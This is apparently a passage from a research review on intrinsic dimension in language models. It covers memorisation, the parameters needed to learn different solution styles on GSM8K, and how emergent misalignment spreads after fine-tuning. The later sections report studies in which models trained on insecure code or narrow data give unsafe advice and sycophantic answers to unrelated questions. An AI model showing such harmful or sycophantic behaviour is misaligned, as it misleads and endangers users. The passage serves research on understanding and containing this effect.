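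Low-dimensional text may be easier to store, as Arnold suggests, but the privacy policy points to another explanation. Standard legal wording appears on many websites with small changes, and the study did not control for near-duplicates. The models may therefore have seen some low-dimensional passages far more often than one would expect from the number of exact copies.

The estimate describes BERT's representation of a passage, not the model that may have memorised it. For a given passage, it is therefore the same for all four GPT-Neo models, although the larger ones memorise more. The result could help identify text at risk of memorisation, but it does not show whether models with lower-dimensional activations memorise more.

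### Counting parameters for reasoning

*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* reports the strongest correlation for any measure called "intrinsic dimension". It fine-tuned Gemma-3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on the word problems in GSM8K, using 14 styles of written solution. For each style, it measured dimension as the smallest number of trainable parameters with which the model could reach a common training accuracy, rather than by box counting on activations.

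The experiments varied this number with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product BA of two smaller trainable matrices. If W is n × n, then B is n × r and A is r × n, so together they contain 2nr parameters. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change to W can use. The table gives some results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The altered problems include versions with new wording, irrelevant sentences or harder arithmetic.

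| Style of solution | Parameters needed (millions) | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Accuracy on altered problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that a computer runs | 1.49 | 62.8 | 43.4 |
| Short explanation | 3.92 | 59.0 | 29.0 |
| Short explanation with eight irrelevant steps | 1,969 | 23.0 | 10.2 |
| Answer only | 5,246 | 14.9 | 6.2 |

Across the 14 styles, those that needed fewer parameters tended to give higher overall accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the larger model and 0.75 for the smaller one. Solution length had correlations of only 0.31 and 0.24. The predictability of the solutions' wording, measured with the model before fine-tuning, correlated with accuracy nearly as strongly as the parameter count did, at 0.82 and 0.63. The parameter count's strong correlation may come partly from the common accuracy target, because a style that is hard to learn will need more parameters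 to reach it.

The "dimension" of 5,246 million exceeds the model's parameter count because two full-rank matrices contain twice as many parameters as the one they modify. The paper distinguishes its measure from the dimension of a data manifold. Its results show that some ways of writing out solutions are easier to learn and carry over better to altered problems.

### How far a fine-tuned behaviour spreads

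No published study appears to compare box-counting dimension, or a nearest-neighbour estimate of it, with how widely a fine-tuned behaviour spreads to new situations. Researchers have studied this spread closely since finding that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why the behaviour spreads so broadly.

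The rate at which a model shows a behaviour on the kind of question it was trained on is a good predictor of its rate on other kinds. Mukherjee and colleagues apply the probit transform, which converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 16%, 50% and 84% become about −1, 0 and 1. After this, the relation between the rates of unsafe advice on medical and do-it-yourself questions was close to a single straight line across five models and many training settings. Predicting each model from lines fitted to the others explained a median of 67% of the variance for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy.

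The slope of the line depended on which layers were trained. For medical and do-it-yourself questions, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, while training only the last three gave 0.37. If unsafe medical advice rose from 50% to 84%, an initial do-it-yourself rate of 16% would rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one. The LoRA rank had little effect on the slope. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, slopes from LoRA fine-tuning differed from those of full fine-tuning by at most 0.13. Restricting the number of directions in which weights can change therefore did little to contain the behaviour, though this is not direct evidence about the dimension of the activations.

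Activations contain some information about which prompts will draw misaligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used a model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt. Prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlations were calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using the best-performing layer, so they overstate how well distance would predict a single answer.

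Moving a whole cloud of test prompts away from the training prompts changes the distances between the two groups but not the cloud's dimension. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used the position of each prompt's activation. Their linear models explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful the answers to individual questions became.

Another clue is where in the prompt a model stores the behaviour. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained models to mention goblins, then replaced some of their activations with those of the original model. It reports that, when the behaviour was confined to one context, replacing activations at the tokens describing that context greatly reduced it. When the behaviour had spread broadly, the replacement worked at the tokens that every prompt shared.

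The outcome also depends on the model's state before fine-tuning. When Wen and colleagues applied the same insecure-code training to different OLMo3 checkpoints, some became more misaligned and others slightly safer.
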